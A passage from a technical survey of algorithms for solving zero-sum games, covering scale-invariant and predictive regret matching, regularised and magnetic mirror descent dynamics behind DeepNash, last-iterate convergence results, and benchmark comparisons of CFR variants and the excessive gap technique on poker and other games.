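where eₜ is the surprise and ρₜ is the length of the totals before round t.

The trial evaluation makes the row player's surprise depend only on A(yₜ − ỹₜ), where yₜ − ỹₜ is the opponent's movement between its two strategies in the round. Let P be the sum of both players' squared movements ‖xₜ − x̃ₜ‖² and ‖yₜ − ỹₜ‖² over the whole run. Up to constants, the two regrets add up to at most 1 + √P − βP, where β is positive because ρₜ never falls below its first nonzero value. This sum cannot be negative, so P cannot exceed a fixed number however long the run. The regrets therefore stay bounded too, and the gap of the plain average falls like 1/T. The argument fails for PRM+ because its totals can shrink, which leaves no guarantee that β is positive.

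A bounded P also gives a rate for the best iterate. At least one of the last T/2 rounds has squared movement of order 1/T. The rule moves whenever a player could gain by changing strategy, so a round with little movement must be close to equilibrium, and its gap is of order 1/√T.

The constants in both rates depend on the game, including on the length of the vector of totals when it first becomes nonzero. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a bound exists that depends only on the number of actions.

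### The condition for game trees

In a game tree, the proof needs an extra assumption. The CFR decomposition writes a player's regret against an equilibrium strategy as a sum of local regrets, each weighted by π\*(I), the probability that the player's own equilibrium actions lead to information set I. The total over both players is never negative. This limits movement at every information set only if all the weights are positive, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the game has a full-reach equilibrium, one that makes them all positive. Under this assumption, IREG-PRM+ inside CFR keeps all local regrets bounded and has the same 1/T and 1/√T rates.

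The algorithm does not need the weights as input. Because the rule is scale-invariant, the proof can absorb each weight into its constants, which become very large when a weight is very small.

The condition is weaker than having a fully mixed equilibrium. Kuhn poker has no fully mixed equilibrium but satisfies the condition, because in one of its equilibria player 1 always starts by checking and so reaches all three of its later decisions, and player 2 never makes more than one decision in a hand. Every game in which each player acts only once also satisfies it. A game fails the condition if a decision follows a move by the same player that is never played in equilibrium, such as a hopeless raise that leads to another betting decision.

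### Doing without the second evaluation

The trial step doubles the number of payoff evaluations per round. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, prove that IREG-PRM+ keeps its guarantees without the trial step. Their version uses the last round's payoffs as its prediction. The prediction error then contains the opponent's whole movement between rounds, but the credit covers only the part from x̃ₜ to xₜ. They control the rest, from xₜ₋₁ to x̃ₜ, through the growth of the totals. Turning a vector by adding something at right angles to it also lengthens it, and the longer the vector of totals is, the less a new payoff can turn it. The proof works for simultaneous and alternating updates and extends to trees under the same full-reach condition.

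Meng and colleagues instead give the prediction a smaller step size than the update of the totals, and leave the totals free to shrink. Their simple asymmetric version, SAPCFR+, uses a third of the last regret vector as its prediction rather than all of it. They prove that each player's regret is of order √T, but this bound does not guarantee an equilibrium under alternation.

Nguyen and colleagues show why one half is special. If the guess is λ times the last regret vector and no entry falls below zero, the formula for the length of the totals becomes

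‖qₜ‖² = ‖qₜ₋₁‖² + λ‖dₜ − dₜ₋₁‖² + (1 − λ)‖dₜ‖² − λ‖dₜ₋₁‖².

At λ = 1/2 the last two terms nearly cancel from round to round, and the corrected quantity ‖qₜ‖² − ‖dₜ‖²/2 never falls. A larger λ lets the totals shrink when predictions are accurate. With a smaller λ they keep growing even when predictions are perfect, as in RM+. Nguyen and colleagues use a corrected squared length of this kind in their proof, and show that one half is the only fixed multiple that satisfies their alternating version of the RVU bound for every payoff sequence. The algorithm may still converge with other multiples, but this proof cannot cover them.

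The table compares the guarantees on matrix games.

| Rule | Rate of the plain average | Current play | Step size to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM+, either order of updates | 1/√T | Fails on the 3-by-3 game | No |
| PRM+, simultaneous | 1/√T | Fails on the 3-by-3 game | No |
| PRM+, alternating | None proved | Converges in tests | No |
| Smooth PRM+ and extragradient RM+ | 1/T | Converges | Yes |
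| IREG-PRM+ | 1/T | Converges | No |
| Half-prediction RM+, alternating | 1/T | Converges | No |

The half-prediction rule loses its advantage with simultaneous updates. Nguyen and colleagues construct a matrix game on which its current play converges under alternating updates but keeps a gap bounded away from zero under simultaneous ones. On 15 sequential games, the alternating half-prediction rule needed fewer iterations and less time than alternating PCFR+ in most comparisons, and it beat the alternating non-shrinking rule on most games. The non-shrinking length is therefore not the only way to get the guarantee.

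### Adaptive gradient descent and the benchmark runs

The length of the totals acts as an inverse learning rate, which suggests setting the learning rate, or step size, directly. Zhang and colleagues do this in adaptive optimistic gradient descent (AdOGD), which projects each step back onto the set of valid strategies and uses a step size of about one over the square root of the sum of squared prediction errors so far. The step size shrinks only when predictions are wrong. Doubling all payoffs doubles the square root and halves the step size, so the strategies stay the same. AdOGD has the same 1/T and 1/√T guarantees as IREG-PRM+, with or without the trial step.

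They ran AdOGD, DCFR, PCFR+ and the non-shrinking rule at every information set of six games:

- the 3-by-3 game
- Kuhn poker
- Leduc poker
- liar's dice
- four-card Goofspiel
- battleship with two turns each on a 2-by-3 board.

Each rule ran with simultaneous and alternating updates, and all but DCFR also ran with a trial step. The horizontal axis of their plots counts payoff evaluations. An ordinary round uses two and a round with a trial step (an extragradient round) uses four, so a thousand evaluations cover 500 ordinary rounds or 250 extragradient rounds.

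No algorithm was best on all six games. Alternation still helped, but much less for AdOGD and the non-shrinking rule than for PCFR+. With simultaneous updates, the current strategies of AdOGD and the non-shrinking rule appeared to converge, while those of PCFR+ did not. The last iterate seemed to converge linearly for most variants, except DCFR and PCFR+ without alternation. The other algorithms therefore eventually overtook DCFR at high precision, except on Leduc poker, where DCFR's average kept a slight lead. Sullins and Kash point out that the best run on each game always used simultaneous or alternating updates, never the extragradient version, which is the one Zhang and colleagues could analyse for the non-shrinking rule.

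The plots count evaluations and leave out the time spent on each update, which somewhat favours the newer rules. Finding γ or projecting onto the valid strategies takes longer than the few simple operations per information set that PCFR+ and DCFR need.

*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) explains part of the linear convergence. In IREG-PRM+, the length of the totals grows to a finite limit in every matrix game, so the step size settles at a positive constant and the rule behaves more and more like a method with a fixed step. The last iterate then converges to a single equilibrium, even if the game has many. Near a unique equilibrium, the rate is linear if the final step size times the largest singular value of a certain matrix is below 1. That matrix contains the payoffs of the actions the equilibrium uses, minus the value of the game.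 The limit was clear enough to check in 184 of 216 random games, and all 184 met the condition. The median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000.

The theorem does not cover game trees, where the linear convergence that Zhang and colleagues observed is still unproven. But the same analysis gives solvers a way to estimate progress with little computation, because near the equilibrium the growth of the squared length in one round is proportional to the squared gap. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, the corresponding quantity followed the gap closely enough for Li and Huang to use it in place of most exact measurements. This took 126 and 64 times fewer best-response computations, respectively, than checking the gap at every iteration.

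### Does scale invariance explain the lead of regret matching?

The hypothesis comes from Chakrabarti, Grand-Clément and Kroer (2024), who distinguished a strong and a weak form of the property in *Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes*. CFR+ and PCFR+ have the strong form, in which rescaling the step size at any one information set leaves play unchanged, so each information set in effect sets its own step size. To isolate the weak form, they built PTB+, which applies the idea behind predictive RM+ to the whole tree at once. Its play stays unchanged only if all its step sizes are rescaled by the same factor.

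Chakrabarti and colleagues found that PCFR+ beat every other algorithm they tested when they measured the average strategies. Among their new methods, PTB+ did best. It beat a smoothed version that needs a step size, even though the smoothed version has a proved rate of 1/T and PCFR+ and PTB+ have only 1/√T. No algorithm was consistently ahead on the last iterate. Chakrabarti and colleagues concluded that the strong form partly explains the speed of CFR+ and PCFR+, though their algorithms also differ in other ways.

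AdOGD is a better test because it plays by gradient steps instead of in proportion to regrets, yet is still scale-invariant at each information set. It mostly performed about as well as PCFR+. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis and argue that little remains special about PCFR+, which they see as roughly gradient descent with a well-chosen adaptive step size. The matrix-game results for smooth PRM+ also fit the hypothesis. Smooth PRM+ is not scale-invariant, but each player makes only one decision in a matrix game, so a single well-chosen step size can be enough.

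Scale invariance cannot be the whole explanation. Regret matching has it in the same form as RM+ but is far slower in practice, and simultaneous PCFR+ has it but its current play does not converge. AdOGD also differs from ordinary optimistic gradient descent in that its step sizes are both local and adapted to the prediction errors during the run. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version with one adaptive step size shared by the whole tree, which would be needed to separate the effects of these two changes.

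## Regularising the game so that current play converges

CFR and plain multiplicative weights rely on the average strategy, and storing the running sums for it doubles a CFR program's permanent memory. Neural networks make averaging harder, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average the strategies they play. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* that Deep CFR, a neural version of CFR, trains an additional network to imitate the average, which adds a second source of error.

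Optimism can make current play converge, which removes the need for averaging, but convergence is sometimes very slow. Another approach is to change the game slightly so that play converges to the changed game's equilibrium, and then to undo the change in stages.

### A fee for leaving a reference strategy

Choose reference strategies xʳ and yʳ that give every action positive probability. Whenever the row player picks row i, it pays the column player a fee of τ ln(x(i)/xʳ(i)), where τ is a positive number. The fee is negative if the player uses the row less often than the reference does. The column player pays a matching fee, so the game remains zero-sum. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, call this a reward transformation. The row player's average fee is τ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the altered payoff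 is

F(x, y) = x·Ay − τ KL(x‖xʳ) + τ KL(y‖yʳ).

Let (x̂, ŷ) be the equilibrium of the altered game, and let D = KL(x̂‖x) + KL(ŷ‖y). In the replicator equation, the payoff of row i is now (Ay)ᵢ − τ ln(x(i)/xʳ(i)). The calculation that showed D to be constant in the original game picks up one new kind of term,

Σᵢ x̂(i) ln(x(i)/xʳ(i)) = KL(x̂‖xʳ) − KL(x̂‖x),

and the result is

dD/dt = F(x, ŷ) − F(x̂, y) − τD.

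Neither player gains by deviating from the equilibrium of the altered game, so F(x, ŷ) ≤ F(x̂, ŷ) ≤ F(x̂, y) and the first two terms sum to at most zero. D therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−τt), and current play converges to the equilibrium. The altered game has only one equilibrium, because the same play cannot converge to two different ones.

The altered equilibrium differs from the original one. The row player's gain from switching to any other strategy x in the original game is at most τ KL(x‖xʳ), because otherwise the switch would also increase its payoff in the altered game. With uniform references and an m-by-n game, the duality gap of (x̂, ŷ) is therefore at most τ(ln m + ln n). The table shows the trade-off in the game A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], where both players choose their first action with probability 0.4 at equilibrium.

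| τ | Altered equilibrium (row 1, column 1) | Its gap in the original game | Time that guarantees a 1,000-fold fall in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.404, 0.396 | 0.016 | 138 |
| 0.2 | 0.418, 0.387 | 0.063 | 35 |
| 1 | 0.489, 0.391 | 0.195 | 7 |

### Moving the reference

To remove the bias, Perolat and colleagues solve the altered game, use its equilibrium as the next reference, and repeat. Let (xₖ, yₖ) be the equilibrium after k repetitions. At this equilibrium every row earns the same after the fee, which means that

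xₖ(i) ∝ xₖ₋₁(i) · exp((Ayₖ)ᵢ/τ).

This is a step of multiplicative weights with learning rate 1/τ, except that the player responds to the opponent's new strategy instead of the old one, which avoids the delay behind the outward spiral. For any equilibrium (x\*, y\*) of the original game, the same algebra as before gives

Dₖ ≤ Dₖ₋₁ − KL(xₖ‖xₖ₋₁) − KL(yₖ‖yₖ₋₁),

where Dₖ is now the divergence from (x\*, y\*) to (xₖ, yₖ). Each move of the reference brings play closer to equilibrium unless play has stopped changing.

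In the example with τ = 1 and a uniform start, the first three altered equilibria are (0.489, 0.391), (0.432, 0.354) and (0.390, 0.366). D falls from 0.040 to 0.016, then 0.0066, then 0.0027. Close to equilibrium, each move of the reference multiplies D by about 1/(1 + 1.44/τ²), which is 0.41 here. At τ = 0.2 the factor is 0.027, but each altered game takes about five times as long to solve. Moving the reference therefore lets the user reach the true equilibrium with a fairly large τ, which is not possible with a fixed reference.

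Perolat and colleagues extend both results to game trees. The rate exp(−τt) still holds if the fee is divided by the probability that the opponent and chance lead to the position. The simpler fee without this division is better suited to learning from sampled games, but the exponent then contains the smallest such probability, which can be tiny. They prove that the moving reference converges if all equilibria are fully mixed, and conjecture that it converges otherwise. The proofs assume continuous time and an exact solution of each altered game.

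They also trained neural networks on Leduc poker while lowering τ from 1. The best final value, 0.05, gave a duality gap of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method that learns an average strategy from two data sets 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game. The networks sometimes diverged with smaller final values of τ. Moving the reference every 75,000 steps made training converge even with very high τ, so the choice of τ mattered less.

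### DeepNash

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then has to infer the opponent's arrangement. Its game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, far too many for a table. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash entirely through self-play, without search and without human games. Its learning rule, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), repeats three steps:

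1. Add the fee for leaving the reference strategy to the rewards, with τ = 0.2.
2. Train the network with an approximation of the replicator dynamics on the altered game for a fixed number of steps.
3. Use the resulting strategy as the new reference.

The second step lasted 10,000 training steps early in the run and 100,000 later. Training took 7.21 million steps, each on a batch of 768 games. To avoid sudden changes, the rewards moved gradually from the old fee to the new one during the first half of each stage. The new reference came from a slowly moving average of the network's weights, so DeepNash does some averaging, but it never has to represent the average of all past strategies.

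The output formula of DeepNash's network gives every legal action positive probability. Perolat and colleagues found that an opponent could exploit this by making harmless waiting moves until DeepNash blundered. They fixed this weakness late in training by removing probabilities below 3% and rounding the rest to multiples of 1/32.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon platform and took third place in the platform's all-time ranking. These results are strong evidence of skill, but they do not show how close DeepNash is to equilibrium, because computing a best response in Stratego is infeasible. The proof does not establish this either, because training ends each stage after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has solved the altered game.

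### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proved convergence for finite steps. Their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, adds a second penalty to the mirror descent form of multiplicative weights. The player maximises

η x·gₜ − ητ KL(x‖xʳ) − KL(x‖xₜ),

and the reference xʳ is called the magnet. The solution is

xₜ₊₁(i) ∝ [xₜ(i) · xʳ(i)^(ητ) · exp(η gₜ(i))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

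At τ = 0 this is ordinary multiplicative weights. For positive τ, the exponent 1/(1 + ητ) slightly reduces the effect of past payoff differences every round. The rule is equivalent to multiplicative weights on the payoffs after the fee, with learning rate η/(1 + ητ).

Sokota and colleagues prove that if η is at most τ/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff, the divergence from the altered equilibrium falls by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per round. A uniform magnet leads to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ). In the example, L = 2, and with the largest allowed η the divergence is guaranteed to fall 1,000-fold within 31 rounds at τ = 1, 694 at τ = 0.2 and about 11,000 at τ = 0.05. Halving τ roughly halves the bias but quadruples the rounds needed. A fixed magnet therefore reaches a gap of ε after about 1/ε²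 rounds, up to logarithmic factors, which is no better than the average of plain multiplicative weights.

The proof also covers game trees if each player uses sequence-form strategies and dilated entropy. Running the update separately at every information set is not guaranteed to converge, but it did in tests on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice and a small version of Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves. To approach a Nash equilibrium, Sokota and colleagues either lowered τ over time or let the magnet trail behind current play. On these four games, both versions did about as well as CFR or better, but CFR+ did best. On Leduc poker, the algorithm reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while the earlier tabular version of reward transformation needed 200,000.

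The versions of magnetic mirror descent that approach a Nash equilibrium move the magnet or lower τ. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains game-playing networks with both R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent, reports that no convergence results are known for these versions. The inequality for Dₖ above would apply if the player solved each altered game exactly before moving the magnet, but a trailing magnet moves while play is still changing.

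### Penalties inside CFR

*The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2022) gave the first convergence proofs for current play in CFR-type algorithms. Its algorithm, Reg-CFR, solves a penalised game with an optimistic form of mirror descent at every information set. The best iterate converges to a Nash equilibrium. The last iterate converges, without a proven rate, to an approximate extensive-form perfect equilibrium, which requires sensible play even in positions that players reach only by mistake. In experiments, the penalty also improved the last iterates of CFR and CFR+.

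Reg-CFR needs a learning rate and a penalty weight. When Ren and colleagues tuned a related method from the same work for their comparison, they chose a penalty weight of 10⁻⁷ in Kuhn poker and 0.01 in liar's dice. This wide range makes it hard to choose a value for a new game.

Regret matching needs no learning rate, but it was harder to analyse. In *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the current strategies of CFR+ converge in penalised games where every action also has a small minimum probability. Their solver, reward transformation CFR+ (RTCFR+), runs CFR+ on a sequence of such games and updates the reference strategy from one game to the next.

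The minimum probability ensures that play reaches every information set, so an equilibrium strategy must be a best response at each one. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Games* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of this work, uses this fact to bound the sum, over the whole run, of the squared distances from current play to the altered equilibrium. The distances must therefore go to zero, but the bound does not give a rate of convergence for current play.

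The proof first assumes a large enough step size. The regret totals may start at any values, and multiplying both the starting totals and the step size by the same constant leaves every strategy unchanged. Any run of CFR+ therefore produces the same strategies as a run with a large enough step size, so the theorem covers every run. Earlier results on step sizes required the totals to start at zero, but larger starting totals may be preferable because they make the first steps less erratic.

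Meng and colleagues call CFR+ parameter-free in this sense. RTCFR+ users still have to set the penalty weight, the minimum probability and the number of rounds between updates to the reference. On nine versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel, liar's dice and battleship, RTCFR+ converged much faster than earlier algorithms proven to converge in the last iterate. It was also the first algorithm with such a proof to do no worse than CFR algorithms that use the average.

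Ren and colleagues try to choose the remaining settings during the run. Their penalty is based on squared Euclidean distance, so each action's loss grows by μ times the difference between its current and reference probabilities. They prove that the gap of the altered equilibrium is at most 2μ in matrix games and that the best iterate approaches this equilibrium at rate 1/√T. Their algorithm regularly computes the duality gap of current play and adjusts the run as follows:

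| Result of the check | Next reference | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at most half the best so far | Current play | 2μ |
| Gap no worse than the best, after at least T rounds | Current play | μ |
| Neither, after 2T rounds | Current play | μ/2 |

The algorithm also discounts old regrets as discounted CFR does, with α = 2 and β = 0.

On four random 10-by-10 matrix games, the gap fell to about 10⁻¹⁶. The adaptive versions were also the fastest on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel. In liar's dice, all versions of CFR were nearly exact within 20 iterations and the tuned settings switched the penalty off, so the results there don't show whether the penalty helps. Tabular R-NaD converged only on Kuhn poker.

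These results required more tuning than the word "adaptive" suggests. Ren and colleagues searched for μ and T separately for each game, and the best T ranged from 1 to 200. Checking the gap every round, which is the default, roughly doubles the computation. Their convergence proof assumes that the algorithm solves each altered game exactly before moving the reference, which they acknowledge is impractical. Their claim that the last iterate converges linearly depends on the gap halving repeatedly, each time within a bounded number of rounds, which they observed but did not prove.

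A second paper by Ren, Sun and colleagues, *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025), applies the method to perfect equilibria. To give each of n actions a probability of at least ε, the player runs regret matching as usual, multiplies the resulting probabilities by 1 − nε and adds ε to each. A larger ε makes play in rarely reached positions improve faster but moves the solution further from a Nash equilibrium, so the algorithm adjusts ε during the run.

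### Playing the running average

In 2025, Cai and colleagues introduced a different construction that makes current play converge without any penalty. Each player runs a learning rule internally but plays the average of all the strategies the rule has produced so far. The strong guarantees that already exist for these averages then apply to current play.

The difficulty is that the internal rule needs the payoffs against the opponent's internal strategy yₜ, while the player sees only payoffs against the average ȳₜ. Since payoffs are linear, the player can recover the missing vector:

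Ayₜ = t·Aȳₜ − (t − 1)·Aȳₜ₋₁.

In the earlier run of optimistic multiplicative weights at η = 0.25, row 1's advantage over row 2 was 0.5 in round 1 and 0.189 in round 2. If the players play averages instead, the column player chooses column 1 with probability 0.469 in round 2, and row 1's advantage is 0.3445. The formula gives 2 × 0.3445 − 0.5 = 0.189, so the internal rule receives the same payoffs as in the original run.

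The gap of current play after T rounds is at most 2(ln m + ln n)/T when the internal rule is optimistic multiplicative weights, the learning rate is 1/2 and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For a thousand actions per player, this guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 2,800 rounds. The bound holds in every round. By contrast, penalty methods with similar rates, such as the regularised extragradient method of Cen, Wei and Chi, set the penalty for a number of rounds chosen in advance and bound the gap only for the final strategy. Cai and colleagues point out that such a guarantee is easy to get, since a player could run any rule for T − 1 rounds and play the average strategy in round T. Lowering the penalty over time removes the need to choose the number of rounds in advance, but the best proved rate is then only about T^(−1/4).

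The construction requires payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, and both players must use it. If the opponent does something else, the recovered payoffs are wrong. A player can guard against this by tracking its own regret and switching to an ordinary rule once it exceeds the logarithmic bound. Recovery also multiplies any error in the observed payoffs by about t, so sampling slows convergence. When players see only the payoff of the action they took, the proved rate drops to about T^(−1/5), which is still the fastest known for current play in that setting.

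The player must still compute and store the running average, so the construction saves no memory and does not help when a neural network represents the strategy. It is useful when the strategies played during learning matter in themselves, for example when each round has real payoffs. For a solver that only has to output a good final strategy, it gives the same answer as ordinary averaging.

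## Measured performance, sampling and scale

A proved convergence rate describes how the error shrinks with the number of rounds on the worst possible game. Someone solving a particular game needs to know how long a solver takes to reach a given accuracy on it, and the answer depends on the units used for accuracy and time.

### Units of error and units of work

Poker papers usually give errors in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), or thousandths of a big blind per game. In limit hold'em the big blind equals the small fixed bet, so this is the same unit as the millibets per hand used in the 2007 CFR experiments. Many researchers aim for an error of 1 mbb/g. In the no-limit games that Libratus played, the big blind was $100, so 1 mbb/g was ten cents a hand.

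The number of rounds is the easiest measure of work, but rounds differ greatly in how long they take. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) tests three solvers on the same file, an endgame with 36 million positions from one of Libratus's hands. LiteEFG, an open-source library, runs on one processor thread. The sparse-matrix solver from *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* and Li and Huang's own solver both run on a graphics processor (GPU).

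| Solver | Rounds | Exploitability (chips) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteEFG | 200 | 12.3 | 2,771 |
| Sparse-matrix solver | 200 | 63.1 | 2.4 |
| GPU-CFR | 200 | 77.2 | 3.2 |
| Sparse-matrix solver | 1,000 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| GPU-CFR | 1,000 | 10.8 | 13.9 |

After 200 rounds, LiteEFG's strategies are at least five times as accurate as those of the other solvers. Both GPU solvers surpass that accuracy by round 1,000, in about 1/200 of the time LiteEFG takes.

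Zhang and colleagues counted payoff evaluations for IREG-PRM+, which removes the effect of the hardware. The AlphaEvolve search scored rules after a fixed number of rounds, which favours rules that suit that number of rounds.

Alternating updates further complicate the count because they need two walks through the game tree per round instead of one. Li and Huang ran four CFR variants on twelve games for 1,000 rounds. Alternating updates gave lower exploitability than simultaneous updates in 44 of 48 comparisons, and in 41 of 48 when each alternating round was counted as twice the work.

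The order also changes which rule wins. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a payoff unit for two poker subgames and battleship.

| Game | Updates | CFR | CFR+ | DCFR | PCFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, last betting round | Simultaneous | 94.5 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 0.91 |
| | Alternating | 5.4 | 0.58 | 0.085 | 0.55 |
| Poker, last two betting rounds | Simultaneous | 209 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 1.5 |
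| | Alternating | 52.5 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Battleship | Simultaneous | 66.6 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| | Alternating | 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.0002 |

With simultaneous updates, PCFR+ had the lowest exploitability on eleven of the twelve games. With alternating updates, PCFR+ and DCFR each had the lowest exploitability on six. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on schedules, describe PCFR+ as the previous best rule for games other than poker.

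### Hedge against regret matching inside CFR

Hedge has a better theoretical bound than regret matching as a local rule inside CFR, yet most solvers use regret matching. Earlier tests found plain Hedge faster in small games and slower in large ones. Brown, Kroer and Sandholm argue in *Dynamic Thresholding and Pruning for Regret Minimization* (2017) that a primary reason regret matching is popular is that it allows pruning, which makes each round faster.

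When the program updates player 1, it weights every position by the probability that player 2 and the deal lead there. If player 2 currently gives an action probability zero, every position below that action has weight zero, and the program can skip the branch without changing any of player 1's regrets. A tree in which each player makes five decisions with three actions each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 endings. If regret matching gives positive probability to two of the opponent's three actions at every decision, the program visits 3⁵ · 2⁵ = 7,776 of them. Plain Hedge never gives an action probability zero, so the program visits all 59,049.

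Brown and Sandholm, in *Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games*, extend pruning to the updating player's own actions. If an action has a total regret of −100 and one round can add at most 4, the total cannot become positive in the next 25 rounds, so the program can ignore the action for that long. This made solving more than ten times faster than with basic pruning.

Brown, Kroer and Sandholm set Hedge's small probabilities to zero so that it could skip parts of the game tree, as regret matching does, and its performance improved substantially. Part of regret matching's measured lead therefore came from faster rounds, which a comparison by number of rounds would not show.

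### The excessive gap technique against CFR

The excessive gap technique, which Yurii Nesterov published in 2005, guarantees an error of order 1/T. It replaces each player's best response with a smoothed one. The smoothed best-response payoffs are

Φ(y) = maxₓ [x·Ay − μ₁d(x)] for the row player, and

φ(x) = min_y [x·Ay + μ₂d(y)] for the column player.

Here d is a penalty that is zero at a central strategy and positive elsewhere, and μ₁ and μ₂ set the amount of smoothing. With an entropy penalty, the row player's smoothed best response gives row i a probability proportional to exp((Ay)ᵢ/μ₁). This is the multiplicative weights formula, applied to current instead of cumulative payoffs.

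Without smoothing, Φ(y) is at least the value of the game and φ(x) is at most the value. With enough smoothing the order can reverse, and the method chooses x and y so that φ(x) ≥ Φ(y) in every round. Smoothing changes the two quantities by at most μ₁Ω₁ and μ₂Ω₂, where Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the largest values of the penalties, so

Gap(x, y) ≤ μ₁Ω₁ + μ₂Ω₂.

Each step reduces the smoothing and moves the strategies just enough to preserve the inequality. The method returns its current strategies, whose gap falls at a rate of 1/T.

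In *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018) compared the technique with CFR on two endgames that Libratus had faced, with 54 million and 176 million endings. One version of the technique tuned only the initial smoothing. A more aggressive version also tried to reduce the smoothing by a fixed fraction, which started at a half and was lowered only when the excessive gap inequality failed. All versions of CFR used alternating updates. The error measure was the duality gap, so the target of 1 mbb corresponds to an exploitability of 0.5 mbb. The table shows approximate results for the smaller endgame.

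| Algorithm | Rounds to a gap of 1 mbb | Payoff evaluations per round | Total evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR+ | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| Excessive gap, aggressive | 400 | 4 or more | 1,800 |
| CFR with regret matching | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 |
| CFR with RM+, equal weights | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 |
| Excessive gap, tuned start only | 3,000 | 3 | 9,000 |

CFR+ and the aggressive version of the excessive gap technique were equally fast per round, but CFR+ was a little over twice as fast per payoff evaluation. RM+ with equal weights was no faster than regret matching in these tests, so CFR+ had an advantage only when it also used linear averaging. On the smaller endgame, CFR+ began to slow down near the end of the run. The excessive gap technique is guaranteed to converge at a rate of at least 1/T, which makes it attractive when high precision is needed.

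*Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2017) reported that tuning made the technique faster than CFR+ in practice. The 2018 paper describes those results more narrowly, stating that the technique outperformed CFR with regret matching and with RM+ on small and medium-sized games.

Optimistic methods also have a 1/T convergence guarantee. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019), in *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games*, found that they converged faster than 1/T on a matrix game where CFR+ converged at only T^(−0.74). They were also fast in Kuhn poker, but CFR+ was faster on deeper game trees.

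### Why a worse bound can go with a faster solver

Measured speed can differ greatly from the proved rate. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, ran CFR and CFR+ on ten random matrix games with a thousand actions per player. The table shows the number of rounds needed, with exploitability averaged over the games.

| Exploitability | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
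| 10⁻³ | 510 | 83 |
| 10⁻⁴ | more than 10,000 | 331 |
| 10⁻⁶ | not reached | 4,836 |

From the second line to the third, CFR+ became 100 times more accurate in 15 times as many rounds, so its error shrank at a rate of about T^(−1.7). At its proved rate of 1/√T, the same improvement would have taken 10,000 times as many rounds.

One reason is that the proofs for CFR and CFR+ treat the opponent as an adversary who could choose any payoffs, whereas the opponent in self-play is another copy of the same rule. Tammelin and colleagues prove a bound on the tracking regret of RM+ that fits self-play better. Tracking regret compares the player with the best sequence of actions that switches at most k − 1 times, instead of with one fixed action. For RM+ it is at most kρ√(nT), with n actions and payoffs that differ by at most ρ within a round. The proof divides the run into k blocks. An action's RM+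 total is never negative at the start of a block, so its value at the end is at least the regret the player built up against that action during the block. The total never exceeds ρ√(nT), so neither does the regret in each block.

In the earlier example of an action with 100 bad rounds followed by 100 good ones, switching once at the right moment would have earned 100. RM+ earned 1.8 less than that, and regret matching earned 100.5 less. This shortfall, the tracking regret, doubles for regret matching when both blocks are twice as long. In self-play the best action keeps changing because the opponent keeps learning, so switching quickly probably helps, although nobody has proved that this gives CFR+ a faster convergence rate.

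Constants also matter, since a 1/T bound with a constant 1,000 times larger than that of a 1/√T bound becomes the better bound only after a million rounds. In the analysis that Kroer and colleagues used for dilated entropy, the constant grows as M²·2^D, where D is the number of decisions a player can make in one hand and M is roughly the number of information sets that one plan can reach. For the earlier example tree with M = 11,110 and D = 4, this factor is about 2 billion. Later analyses give much smaller constants, but practical versions of these methods still use tuned step sizes, which CFR does not need.

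Bowling, Burch and colleagues report in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that few entrants in the annual computer poker competition used the excessive gap technique, because it did not combine easily with sampling and did not work with abstractions in which players forget earlier cards.

### Solving limit hold'em

The largest computation with CFR+ produced Cepheus, which plays heads-up limit hold'em. The game has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets after merging those that differ only by a relabelling of suits, about a thousand times more than any game with hidden information solved before. Storing a regret total and a running strategy sum for every action, at four bytes each, would take 262 terabytes.

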